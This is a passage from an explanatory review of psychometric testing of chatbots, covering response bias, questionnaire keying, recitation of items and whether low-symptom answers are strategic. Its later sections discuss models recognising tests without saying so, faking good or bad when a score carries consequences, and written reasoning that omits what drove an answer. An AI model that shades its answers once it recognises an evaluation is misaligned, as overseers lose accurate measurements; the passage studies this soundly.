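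The two readings are compatible, and each fits a different part of the data. The technical themes stayed common in every style, so it is reasonable to call them a stable pattern, though they may reflect little more than the models' knowledge of how developers build chatbots. The anxiety scores fit role-play better, because the high scores disappeared when the model stopped being a client, though it still described its training and constraints. If the stable pattern is compatible with any score from 0 to the severe range, depending on the interview, it does not predict the GAD-7 result.

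Whether a chatbot is playing a part may not matter much for safety testing. Khadangi and colleagues point out that a company that tests its chatbot only with neutral questions could miss what the chatbot tells a user after a long, intimate conversation. A chatbot that describes itself as ashamed and afraid may affect a distressed user either way.

The researchers suggest giving the models other identities in future experiments, which would be a good test of the two readings. Gemini could play an accountant with an ordinary childhood, go through the same warm therapy, and then take the GAD-7. If it still scored about 13, the therapy role alone would account for the score. A much lower score would suggest that being asked to speak as Gemini also raises the score.

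## Response bias: answers that follow the scale and not the question

Chat models report far more anxiety in the role of therapy clients than in a neutral interview, so their answers depend on the conversation. If a model has a strong response bias, such as a habit of picking the first option, its answers may depend much less on the individual item, and part of its score then reflects the layout of the form.

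Response bias in some early language models was so strong that each model gave the same answer to almost every statement. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, gave about 1,000 Big Five statements to five models that had only been pre-trained. GPT-NeoX-20B chose "Very Accurate" for 98.9% of them, although the list includes both "Make friends easily" and "Prefer to be alone". OPT-30B chose "Moderately Inaccurate" for 93.1%.

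Song and colleagues also printed the answer options in reverse order, which shouldn't matter to a respondent who reads them. GPT-NeoX-20B's neuroticism score fell from 3.60 to 2.38. This is almost exactly what we would expect from a respondent who always ticks the first box, because reversing the options turns each 5 into a 1 and a score of 3.60 into 6 − 3.60 = 2.40. The change moved the model from above the human average of 2.80 to below it.

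### Separating trait from bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), measured how much of this behaviour remains in newer models. They tested 56 models with post-training, of which 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The 29 instruments were the five trait scales of a 300-item Big Five inventory and 24 measures of risk-taking, which ranged from self-report scales to choices between lotteries. They compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 on risk. In the main version of the experiment, each model received each item in a separate conversation at temperature 0.

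They describe each answer with this formula:

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

- x_ij is the answer of respondent i to item j.
- m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- k_j is the keying of the item, +1 if it is forward-keyed and −1 if it is reverse-keyed.
- θ_i is the respondent's level of the trait.
- b_i is the respondent's response bias, positive for a preference for high numbers and negative for a preference for low ones.
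- ε_ij is noise, meaning whatever else affected that one answer.

A high trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a bias moves both in the same direction. Over many items the noise roughly cancels, so a respondent's average answer is F_i = θ_i + b_i on the forward-keyed items and R_i = 2m − θ_i + b_i on the reverse-keyed items. Subtracting one average from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives an estimate of each:

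trait: θ̂_i = m + (F_i − R_i)/2

bias: b̂_i = (F_i + R_i)/2 − m

Suppose a model's average answer is 3.2 on forward-keyed neuroticism items such as "I worry about things" and 4.4 on reverse-keyed ones such as "I keep my cool". Its estimated trait level is 3 + (3.2 − 4.4)/2 = 2.4, and its estimated bias is (3.2 + 4.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. These estimates indicate fairly low neuroticism and a strong bias toward high numbers.

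If a test used only the forward-keyed items, this model's neuroticism score would be 3.2, slightly above the midpoint. With only the reverse-keyed items, it would be 6 − 4.4 = 1.6, which looks exceptionally calm. The gap between the two scores is always twice the bias. A test designer can therefore get either profile from the same model by choosing which items to include.

Meyer and colleagues compared forward-only and reverse-only profiles for every model. The average size of the bias was 0.48 in open models and 0.23 in proprietary ones. It was also larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30), perhaps because the models' training data contained more text about personality tests.

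### Which of the two varies more

The same formula shows whether a group of respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias. If they differ mainly in trait, those with high averages on forward-keyed items will have low averages on reverse-keyed ones. If they differ mainly in bias, those with high averages on one will have high averages on the other. In symbols, where σ_θ² is the variance of the trait and σ_b² the variance of the bias:

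Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

The covariance is positive when bias varies more and negative when the trait does. If trait and bias are independent of each other, F and R both have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², so their correlation is

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

Rearranging this gives the share of the systematic variation that comes from bias:

σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

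For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.68 among the models and −0.82 among the people. The bias share is therefore (1 + 0.68)/2 = 0.84 for models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 0.09 for people. The correlations for all five traits were:

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | 0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.75 |
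| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.59 | −0.82 |

Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people. The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items, and bias still accounts for about 78 to 87% of the variation between the remaining models. The correlations hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues removed the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, so trouble with the word "not" doesn't explain the result either.

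The exact percentages are less certain than the contrast with people. The 95% confidence interval for the neuroticism correlation runs from 0.51 to 0.80, which corresponds to a bias share between 76% and 90%. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent respondents. For example, it counts the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 separately.

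### Why a one-directional test looks reliable

Response bias also affects Cronbach's alpha. After reverse-scoring, two items keyed in the same direction have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b² (trait variance plus bias variance), and two items keyed in opposite directions have a covariance of σ_θ² − σ_b². If a test has only forward-keyed items, every pair is keyed in the same direction, so bias makes the items look consistent just as a trait would.

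In the invented example below, a group of models takes a ten-item test. The models don't differ in the trait the test is meant to measure. Bias accounts for 60% of the variance in each answer, and noise for the other 40%.

| Reverse-keyed items | Average correlation between items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 5 of 10 | −0.07 | −1.67 |

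Response bias alone produces a Cronbach's alpha that most psychologists would consider excellent when no items are reverse-keyed. When five are, alpha is negative because the bias moves scores on oppositely keyed items in opposite directions.

The real results follow this pattern. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items in the models' answers was 0.61, and alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. For people the figure was −0.41, and their answers stayed consistent on balanced instruments. A high alpha from a group of models is therefore weak evidence of a trait unless the instrument is balanced.

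Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten conditions. They presented each item in a fresh context in some conditions and kept the earlier items and answers visible in others. They also reversed the order of the options, read the answers from token probabilities, and filled the context with the real answers of the 1,507 people in the risk study. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions.

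The format could still affect scores, since all the scores on an instrument could fall by the same amount without changing how well its items correlate. None of the ten conditions put a whole questionnaire in one prompt, and the proprietary models were tested only in the main version, which presented each item in isolation.

### Not the human habit of agreeing

The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Some of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, whereas we would expect most to lean towards agreement if they had learned acquiescence from human text.

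*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested for acquiescence directly, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Five models received several versions of each question in separate requests. The neutral version asked, for example, whether a clause was valid or void. Another version asked whether the clause was valid, and a third asked whether the model disagreed that it was valid. A model that tends to agree should choose "valid" more often when asked whether the clause is valid than when asked the neutral version.

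In English, all five models were less likely to choose an answer when the question suggested it. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 when the question offered both options, but said "yes" to it only 1,249 times when the question suggested it. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the counts don't support this well. When asked whether it disagreed, GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, which Braun treats as an increase over the 1,265 times it chose the second option in the neutral version. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which was the first option in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times, so it said "no" less often than it would have if its answers had been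 consistent. The same is true of the other four models. The English results fit better with a tendency to reject the statement in the question, or with a preference for the first option in the neutral version, where the order never changed.

The cause of the bias in questionnaires is also unclear. Meyer and colleagues doubt that it comes from post-training, because a habit of pleasing the user would bias all models in the same direction. But developers could train their models in ways that bias them in different directions. Meyer and colleagues tested no models without post-training, so their study can't settle the question. The models that Song and colleagues tested had no post-training, and their answers still didn't depend on the statements, which suggests that pre-training alone can produce the problem, at least in older models.

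### What a total of 0 or 16 can show

Since all GAD-7 items are forward-keyed, the form provides only the sum of anxiety and response bias, θ + b. On its scale from 0 to 3, an average answer of 0 could come from a respondent with no anxiety and no bias, or equally from one with anxiety at the midpoint, 1.5, and a bias of −1.5 towards the lowest option. A high alpha wouldn't help to tell them apart.

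A respondent who gives the same answer to all seven GAD-7 items can only score 0, 7, 14 or 21. Khadangi and colleagues tested seven product modes in two formats, which produced 14 GAD-7 totals. Five were 0 and five were 7, the score for answering "Several days" to every item. Mixed answers can also add up to 7, and a model playing a mildly anxious client might choose "Several days" every time on purpose. The individual answers would show how many of the 7s came from uniform answers, but not why the model answered that way.

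A fixed preference for the lowest option can't explain why scores change with the format or the style of interview. The bias would have to change too, which is possible when a model gets the whole questionnaire at once and can easily repeat its first answer.

The PSWQ is much more informative. TIP 26's *Penn State Worry Questionnaire (PSWQ)*, part of an American guide to treating substance use disorder in older adults, contains all 16 items and the scoring rules. Respondents rate each statement from 1, "not at all typical of me", to 5, "very typical of me". Eleven items are forward-keyed, such as "I worry all the time". Five are reverse-keyed (items 1, 3, 8, 10 and 11), such as "I never worry about anything". Giving the same rating to every item produces these totals:

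| Rating given to every item | Points from 11 forward-keyed items | Points from 5 reverse-keyed items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| 3 | 33 | 15 | 48 |
| 4 | 44 | 10 | 54 |
| 5 | 55 | 5 | 60 |

An answer sheet with the same rating on every item scores between 36 and 60. The lowest possible score, 16, requires a rating of 1 on all eleven forward-keyed items and 5 on all five reverse-keyed items. The highest, 80, requires the opposite.

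ChatGPT Extended, ChatGPT Standard and Grok Expert all scored 16 when they received the whole form. They gave the lowest rating to statements describing worry and the highest to statements such as "I find it easy to dismiss worrisome thoughts", so F = 1 and R = 5. The estimated trait level is therefore 3 + (1 − 5)/2 = 1, the lowest possible, and the estimated bias is (1 + 5)/2 − 3 = 0. ChatGPT Extended's score of 80 with one question per turn also implies zero bias, so its fall from 80 to 16 came entirely from a change in how it responded to the items' content.

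This assumes the scoring was correct. If someone had added the raw ratings without reversing the five items, sixteen 1s would also total 16, and sixteen 5s would total 80. Khadangi and colleagues state that they followed the published rules, and the raw answers would confirm it.

Scores in the middle of the PSWQ range remain ambiguous. With one question per turn, ChatGPT Standard scored 47, Gemini Fast 49 and Grok Fast 51, all close to the 48 points for choosing the middle option every time. The models can't have given the same answer to every item, since none of these scores appears in the table, but they could easily have chosen 3 for most items. The scores could also reflect moderate worry.

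The keying also limits how much bias can inflate the PSWQ's alpha. Eleven items are keyed in one direction and five in the other, so if people differed only in bias and answered without noise, alpha would be 0.59, compared with 1 on the GAD-7. People's actual answers to the PSWQ are far more consistent than bias alone could make them. *Self-Efficacy, Flow, Affect, Worry and Performance in Elite World Cup Ski Jumping* cites an alpha of 0.93 from the original study of a normal population.

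The three modes with the minimum PSWQ score also scored 0 on the GAD-7 when they received the whole form. Their PSWQ answers evidently depended on the wording of the items, so their GAD-7 answers probably did too. This makes a blind preference for the first option a less likely explanation for the GAD-7 zeros, but doesn't rule it out, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within an inventory than between different types of instrument.

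Researchers could check the GAD-7 more directly by reversing the options on some of its items. If three of the seven items listed "Nearly every day" first, a model that always picked the first option would score 3 × 3 = 9, while one that reported no symptoms would still score 0. A model that picked the digit 0 or the words "Not at all" whatever the question would also score 0, so the labels would need to change too. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on half the items of a test, which is a similar remedy, but have not tried it. In their experiment, reversing the scale on every item did not remove the pattern.

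Adding reverse-keyed items is another option, though people don't always treat them as exact opposites of the other items. In *Validation of the Penn State Worry Questionnaire* (2026), 254 Afghan students had higher average scores on two reverse-keyed items than on the rest, possibly because of the wording. Meyer and colleagues' formula has no term for how easy an item is to agree with, so such a difference would appear as bias in every respondent. It would not affect the correlation between forward and reverse averages, because adding the same amount to everyone's average doesn't change a correlation.

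### What the bias share leaves out

A bias share of 84% means that bias accounts for 84% of the variance between models, not that 84% of any one model's answers ignore the question. The share can be high because biases vary a lot or because traits hardly vary. Suppose the variance of the bias is 0.04 in both people and models. If the trait variance is 0.36 in people and 0.01 in models, the bias share is 10% for people and 80% for models.

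Models may well differ little in their traits, since developers train most of them to be similar kinds of assistant. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Comparisons of models before and after post-training also suggested that post-training moves scores towards socially desirable traits. If every model became calmer by the same amount, the correlation that Meyer and colleagues use would not change.

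A strong shared profile probably doesn't fully explain their result. The models' scores clustered near the midpoint of each trait, but if the models had all learned to be calm and agreeable, their scores should be well away from it. Many of the models apparently responded only weakly to the content of the items.

That is less surprising given the size of the models. The median in the comparison of small and large models was 7.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the main commercial chatbots. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and none of the correlations with size was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was clear on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their forward and reverse averages were still positively correlated, but ten models are too few for a reliable estimate.

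Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range, but this depends on the human benchmark. The typical bias of the proprietary models matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The models look more biased when compared with the "average human", whose answers are the averages of everyone's. The researchers prefer this comparison because averaging removes noise from the human answers, but it also cancels the biases of people who lean in opposite directions, which makes people look less biased than they are.

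Models also seem to differ in how they respond to content, even if Big Five scores barely show it. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, excitement and morality, with five ratings of each word per quality. They separated the variation in ratings into what the models shared, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular response to each word, and noise. These particular responses accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with gender. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other qualities than from other models' ratings. The study did not test whether these differences predict anything about behaviour.

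In Meyer and colleagues' formula, "trait" means anything that moves answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, including a tendency to give socially desirable answers. The finding that response bias accounts for most of the differences between models is therefore compatible with GPT-4's shift towards desirable answers when given more questions at once.

The formula also does not require a trait to be stable, since ChatGPT Extended's estimated trait level on the PSWQ fell from 5 to 1 between formats.

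## Recognising the test, and whether low scores are strategic

ChatGPT Extended could get the lowest possible score on the worry questionnaire only by responding to what the items said. This makes it reasonable to ask whether the model was trying to look well, as Khadangi and colleagues implied when they first called such answers "strategically low-symptom". The answer depends on what a model can tell about a test and whether it uses that knowledge to influence anyone.

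### Four kinds of recognition

A model may be able to tell that a text is a questionnaire, name the instrument, recite its items, or work out which answers produce which score. These abilities are separate, and researchers test them in different ways.

Researchers can test whether a model recognises a questionnaire by showing it a few items and asking, as Salecha and colleagues did with five. They can also look for unprompted remarks in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) contains instructions for judging such reasoning, which score the belief that a question comes from or resembles a test separately from the belief that the user is testing the model. The distinction matters for symptom scales because someone who pastes the GAD-7 into a chat may want help with their own answers. A model could therefore recognise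 the form without inferring that anyone is assessing the model.

Researchers usually test whether a model can name a questionnaire by asking it directly, as Khadangi and colleagues did in all 100 sessions of experiment I1. Reciting the questionnaire is harder because the model has to supply the wording itself. Knowing how the answers are scored matters most on instruments with reverse-keyed items. On the GAD-7 this knowledge is trivial because the prompt shows the number of points beside each answer.

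### What models can recite and what they can score

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested recitation and scoring in 21 models. The questionnaires, none of which is a symptom scale, were the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the Short Dark Triad (which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and others about values and moral foundations.

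To test recitation, they gave a model the name of an inventory and the number of an item, and asked for the exact text. They measured how close the reply was in meaning to the real item, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.31, so the typical model came no closer than a short definition of the trait, which scores 0.32 even though it includes nothing specific to the item. GPT-5 did much better, with 0.56 overall and 0.67 on the Big Five Inventory.

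In a second test, Han and colleagues removed the most informative word from each item, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked models to fill it in. On average, models recovered 39% of the words, and GPT-5 recovered 79%. Some of these words may have been guessed from context, since models did best on the values questionnaire, whose items are short portraits of a person and give more context than a brief Big Five statement.

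In three further tests on scoring, the model had to match each item to the trait it measures, state how many points each answer option earns, and choose the option that would produce a specified score. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the four inventories. Trait matching uses the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and the last two columns show the average error in points.

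| Model | Missing words recovered | Matching items to traits | Error in stating points | Error in hitting a target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33% | 0.88 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18% | 0.78 | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| Average of 21 models | 39% | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
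| Random guessing | – | 0.10–0.33 | 1.60–1.94 | 1.73–2.17 |

Models that did well on one of these tasks could do poorly on another. Qwen3 235B recovered few of the missing words but hit the target scores almost perfectly. GPT-4o could accurately state the points for each answer but often missed the target. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than guessing at stating the points. Its error on the Big Five Inventory was 2.25, close to the 2.40 it would get by listing every item's points backwards, so it may have known the scale but reversed it.

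Han and colleagues treat all of these results as signs of data contamination. This explanation is more convincing for the missing words than for the scoring. A model can identify a statement about worrying as a measure of neuroticism, and "strongly disagree" as the low-scoring answer, without having been trained on the questionnaire. They also conclude that models can "strategically" produce a desired score. But their prompt told the model which score to produce, so the test measures an ability needed for faking and provides no evidence that a model uses it unasked.

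Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran a stricter recitation test on the 37 models in their study of simulated employees. They asked for a numbered item from a named instrument, or showed one item and asked for the next. They scored each reply by the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the real item, divided by the length, and treated 0.30 or less as substantially verbatim. No model met this threshold on more than 4.7% of items, and 22 models never met it. GPT-5.4 and Claude models usually replied that they didn't know. Some others produced plausible items that were very different from the real ones.

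The recall rate was also unrelated to how closely a model's answers resembled those of real employees, with a rank correlation of −0.04. This is weak evidence because recall rates varied little, with most models at zero and the rest below 5%. The test also used only the Lithuanian translations. GLM-5.1 could not recite the Lithuanian items but wrote in English that the work performance questionnaire has 18 items and began to list them. A model that fails to recite a rare translation may therefore still be familiar with the instrument, and the English GAD-7 is far more common online than these translations.

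Recitation probably explains little of why models give low-symptom answers. GPT-4 still shifted towards desirable answers when the items were paraphrased, and a model can choose the healthiest option on a questionnaire it has never processed before.

### What "strategic" should mean

On a strict definition, an answer is strategic if the model represents the text as a test, represents what a score would lead someone else to think or do, and chooses the answer to produce that effect. "Represents" means only that the information is present inside the model and influences what it writes, which doesn't require consciousness. A model that names the GAD-7 and then scores 0 has met the first condition, but its answers don't show whether it has met the other two.

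The third condition is a causal claim, so it can be tested by changing the consequences of a score while keeping everything else the same. A strategic respondent should then answer differently. For example, someone who hides anxiety from an employer has a reason to report it to an insurer that pays for treatment only above a certain score.

Psychologists call the first kind of distortion faking good and the second faking bad. People fake for recognisable purposes. A job applicant, for example, may exaggerate their emotional stability to get hired. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided socially desirable answers into impression management, a deliberate attempt to influence an audience, and self-deception, a sincere but overly favourable view of oneself. An applicant who conceals frequent irritation and one who fails to notice it may both tick "Not at all", but only the first is being strategic.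 Anonymity helps to separate the two, because impression management should shrink when nobody will find out who gave the answers, while self-deception should stay the same.

A language model could have something similar to the second kind. If post-training has taught it to describe itself as calm and helpful, it will do so for any audience, whether or not the description is accurate. Its scores would be as flattering as those of a respondent managing an impression.

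Some clinical inventories, unlike the GAD-7, contain validity scales to detect distortion. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire used in psychiatric assessment, has a lie scale much like the one in the Eysenck questionnaire. Another of its scales lists experiences that very few people report, and a high score on it suggests exaggeration or careless answering.

A lie scale is of little use with a chatbot because its denials may be true, but the scale of rare experiences might be more informative. A clinician would suspect exaggeration in a person who scored 72 out of 72 for shame, as Gemini Pro did. Discussion of strategic answering has concentrated on low scores, but if a model can understate symptoms for effect, it can also overstate them.

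### What happens when a good score is useful

Psychologists often study faking by asking people to do it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* applies this method to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire as 50 invented people with known personalities, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, all five traits shifted in the desirable direction in every model, by amounts comparable to those in human studies of instructed faking. With pairs of equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were statistically significant. The study shows that the models can fake a good impression when asked, but not that they do so unasked.

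Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, came closer to the third condition by describing the purpose of the assessment without telling the model how to answer. They gave seven models about 1,000 everyday scenarios for each of the three Dark Triad traits, each with four possible responses, two of which expressed the trait. In the baseline condition, they told the models that their answers were private and would not be judged, scored or shared. In another, the model was applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre, and in a third, a court was considering whether it was ready to return to society.

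Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism in these conditions, especially in the job application. All seven scored lower on psychopathy in the job condition, although some were already near zero. In the court condition, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 scored higher on psychopathy.

Popa and colleagues also reversed the incentive in one condition, where the model was applying for a senior post that involved decisions harmful to employees. Most models then scored above the baseline on Machiavellianism and narcissism. This is what we would expect if the models were answering strategically, and it counts against the idea that they habitually give admirable answers to every assessment.

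However, the prompts changed the character along with the consequences. A treatment centre suggests a caring applicant, and a restructuring job suggests a tough one. A model could produce the same shifts by writing what a typical applicant for each post would say, without considering how anyone would use the score. Results were mixed in the last condition, where a defendant could receive treatment instead of prison if the court found signs of impairment. This is not very surprising, since a defendant gains little by appearing manipulative or vain.

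The effects were much larger when the prompt told the models to appear ruthless, with Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rising by more than 70 percentage points in most models. An inability to produce high scores therefore does not explain the smaller shifts in the earlier conditions. Popa and colleagues describe the changes as adaptation to incentives and social cues, and decline to call them intentional impression management, which would be a stronger claim than their design supports.

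### Five explanations of a healthy answer sheet

At least five factors could explain why ChatGPT and Grok Expert gave low-symptom answers when they received a whole questionnaire at once. Several could be true together, and the explanation may differ between products.

If models are deliberately managing impressions, their scores should move in whichever direction serves their purpose, and only after they have recognised the test. ChatGPT Extended and Grok Expert fit this pattern, with lower symptom scores and higher empathy scores. The results of Popa and colleagues also make such behaviour more plausible in general. But the whole-form prompts mentioned no consequences and asked for honest answers, and a therapy client has little reason to hide symptoms from a therapist. O'Malley's models gave healthier answers to whole forms even when they were imagining a random member of the public, whose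 good health would not improve the model's own image. In I1, models that could name the GAD-7 usually reported moderate or severe anxiety after a therapy interview, perhaps because they judged that the interviewer wanted an anxious client. But if impression management can explain both a score of 0 and a score of 15, the scores alone can't be evidence for it.

A model might also have learned a direct link between test-like text and healthy or assistant-like answers. It could then give these answers without considering who will read them, much as a person says "fine, thanks" when a colleague asks how they are. If so, the model should give healthy answers to any text that looks like a test, including a newly written one, and telling it that nobody will read the answers should not change them. The link would explain why GPT-4's scores improved when Salecha and colleagues only told it that it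 was taking a Big Five survey. The main problem for this explanation is that Gemini Fast and Grok Fast both reported more symptoms on most scales when they received the whole form. Post-training could have created the link in only some products, but then the explanation has to be established separately for each one.

The form may instead cause the model to drop the client role. A page of instructions, numbered statements and answer options looks like a task for an assistant, so a model that has been speaking as a therapy client may stop when it receives one. The neutral interviews of I1 suggest that these products normally score near zero, even with one question per turn. On this view, scores fall because the form removes the role that had raised them, and repeating the role next to the form should bring the symptoms back. Gemini Pro's high whole-form scores would mean that it stayed in character.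 However, Khadangi and colleagues asked every model to remain the client in both formats, so the form would have had to override an explicit request. The explanation also can't account for the results of Salecha and colleagues or O'Malley, whose models weren't given a client role.

A simpler possibility is that the model copies its earlier answers. A model that starts with 0 would then tend to finish with a total of 0, and one that starts with 3 would tend to finish near the maximum, which could explain both ChatGPT's scores and Gemini's. If so, the first item should get roughly the same answer in both formats, and later answers should be close to it. Sandhan and colleagues found that planted answers can strongly influence later ones. But ChatGPT and Grok Expert reached the minimum on the worry questionnaire, which a model can't do by repeating the same number, because some items are reverse-scored.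 A model could still repeat a description of itself, so that after presenting itself as calm it continues to do so on the reversed items. Neither version explains why the first answer is low, or why copying should have so much less effect with one question per turn, when the earlier answers are also visible.

Finally, "Not at all" may be a plain factual denial by a system that has no body and no last two weeks. This predicts low scores on anything that requires human experience, whether it is unhealthy or not. The battery contains a suggestive case, a questionnaire about mystical experiences such as a sense of unity. It isn't a symptom scale, yet ChatGPT Extended's score fell from 72 to 0 out of 150 when it received the whole form, and ChatGPT Standard's fell from 57 to 0. (A respondent who wanted to seem sane during a psychiatric assessment might deny mystical experiences too.)

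Other scores fit a denial of any inner life less well. When given a self-consciousness scale all at once, both ChatGPT modes scored 0 for social anxiety, but 17 and 15 out of 27 for the habit of examining one's own thoughts and motives. A system that denied having any inner life should have scored near zero on both. On the worry questionnaire, a respondent with no worrisome thoughts would also presumably answer that finding such thoughts easy to dismiss is not typical of them. That answer adds 5 points instead of 1, for a total of 20. The models scored 16, so they described someone who handles worry well.

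ChatGPT scored near zero in neutral interviews, so the simplest explanation is that it returned to its usual self-description. That self-description seems to combine factual denial with a preference for healthy and admirable answers, and a learned link would account for the preference. Deliberate impression management is possible, but no published result shows that any of these models represented the effect its score would have on a reader, or chose its answers for that reason.

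### What the models say about their answers

When ChatGPT and Grok received the whole form, they often named the questionnaire and then gave the answers a person would consider best for appearing healthy. A model can name a questionnaire without saying that recognising it affected the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates the two in a four-grade scale: no sign of awareness, faint hints, clear recognition of a possible test, and an explicit statement that this recognition changes the answer. A reply that only names the GAD-7 is below the top grade. Khadangi and colleagues report that the models identified the instruments, but the 2026 version of their paper quotes no model explaining why its answers were low.

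A model's silence about being tested is also not good evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. The same study treats the rates at which models mention an evaluation as lower bounds on how often they recognise one. Research in 2025 and 2026 has found that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, sometimes without saying so. A Gemini model that never mentions a form's purpose may have identified it as well as one that states it in the first line.

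Remarks about being tested can also come from the role a model is playing. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers gave a series of prompts to AI characters with different personalities. The character designed to be wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being evaluated. It complained of a "lightning round" of scenarios and later speculated about what the evaluator was comparing. Because suspicion was part of its description, these remarks may partly reflect the model staying in character. Each character received each prompt only once, all in one conversation, and the remarks became more frequent as the conversation went on. The researchers call the observations illustrative and suggest measuring awareness separately for each character. The same advice applies to a model playing a therapy client.

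If a model wrote, before filling in the GAD-7, that it would choose zeros in order to seem well, this would be the best evidence so far for strategic answering. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Models often leave the hint out and give another justification. A model trained on stories about deceptive machines can also write a scheming explanation for an answer it would have given anyway. If researchers can edit the model's reasoning, they could delete the sentence about seeming well and see whether the model still chooses zeros.

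### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would cross format with role, which Khadangi and colleagues varied separately, and also vary the consequences of a score. Two formats, two roles (therapy client and neutral respondent), two sets of items and three sets of consequences make 24 combinations. At 25 sessions each, that is 600 sessions per model, which is practical through a programming interface that fixes the model version and settings.

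An experiment could compare the published GAD-7 with a second set of items that asks about the same problems in new words, such as how often the respondent revisits a decision after making it. Researchers would first need to check that people score similarly on both sets. They could then give the model the new items either as a form or as casual questions spread through a conversation. If the new items produce healthy answers only as a form, the layout matters more than familiarity with the GAD-7. If the casual questions also produce healthy answers, the model may be describing itself as it usually does.

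The researchers have to measure recognition before the model's first answer, but asking about it could alert the model. They therefore make two copies of its context just before it answers. In one copy, they ask what the text is, who might use the answers and what that person would conclude from a high score. In the other, the model fills in the questionnaire without these extra questions. The model's replies in the first copy show what it could have worked out at that point, but not whether it did so in the second.

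The three prompts would differ as little as possible. One would mention no consequences, another would say that the operator will keep using the model only if it scores below 5, and the third would say the same for a score of 10 or more. All three would ask for accurate answers and leave the role unchanged, which avoids the main weakness in the design of Popa and colleagues. A fourth prompt is needed as a control, because a model might treat the stated threshold as a hint about what the user wants. It would say that the operator expects a score of 10 or more, without attaching any benefit to it. If the expectation alone raises scores as much as the benefit does, compliance is enough to explain the increase, without assuming that the model is being strategic.

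Three small additions would help test the other explanations. In some sessions, the prompt would repeat the client role directly above the form. In others, the researchers would fill in the first answer as "Nearly every day". The questionnaire would also include a few statements that suggest good health but are false for a system without a body, such as "I sleep soundly". The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that normally gives low-symptom answers to the whole form.

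| Explanation | A high score brings the benefit | Client role repeated above the form | First answer set to the maximum | "I sleep soundly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression management | Symptoms rise | Little change | Later answers stay low | Agrees |
| Learned link | Little change | Little change | Later answers stay low | Agrees |
| Displaced client role | Little change | Symptoms rise | Later answers may rise | No clear prediction |
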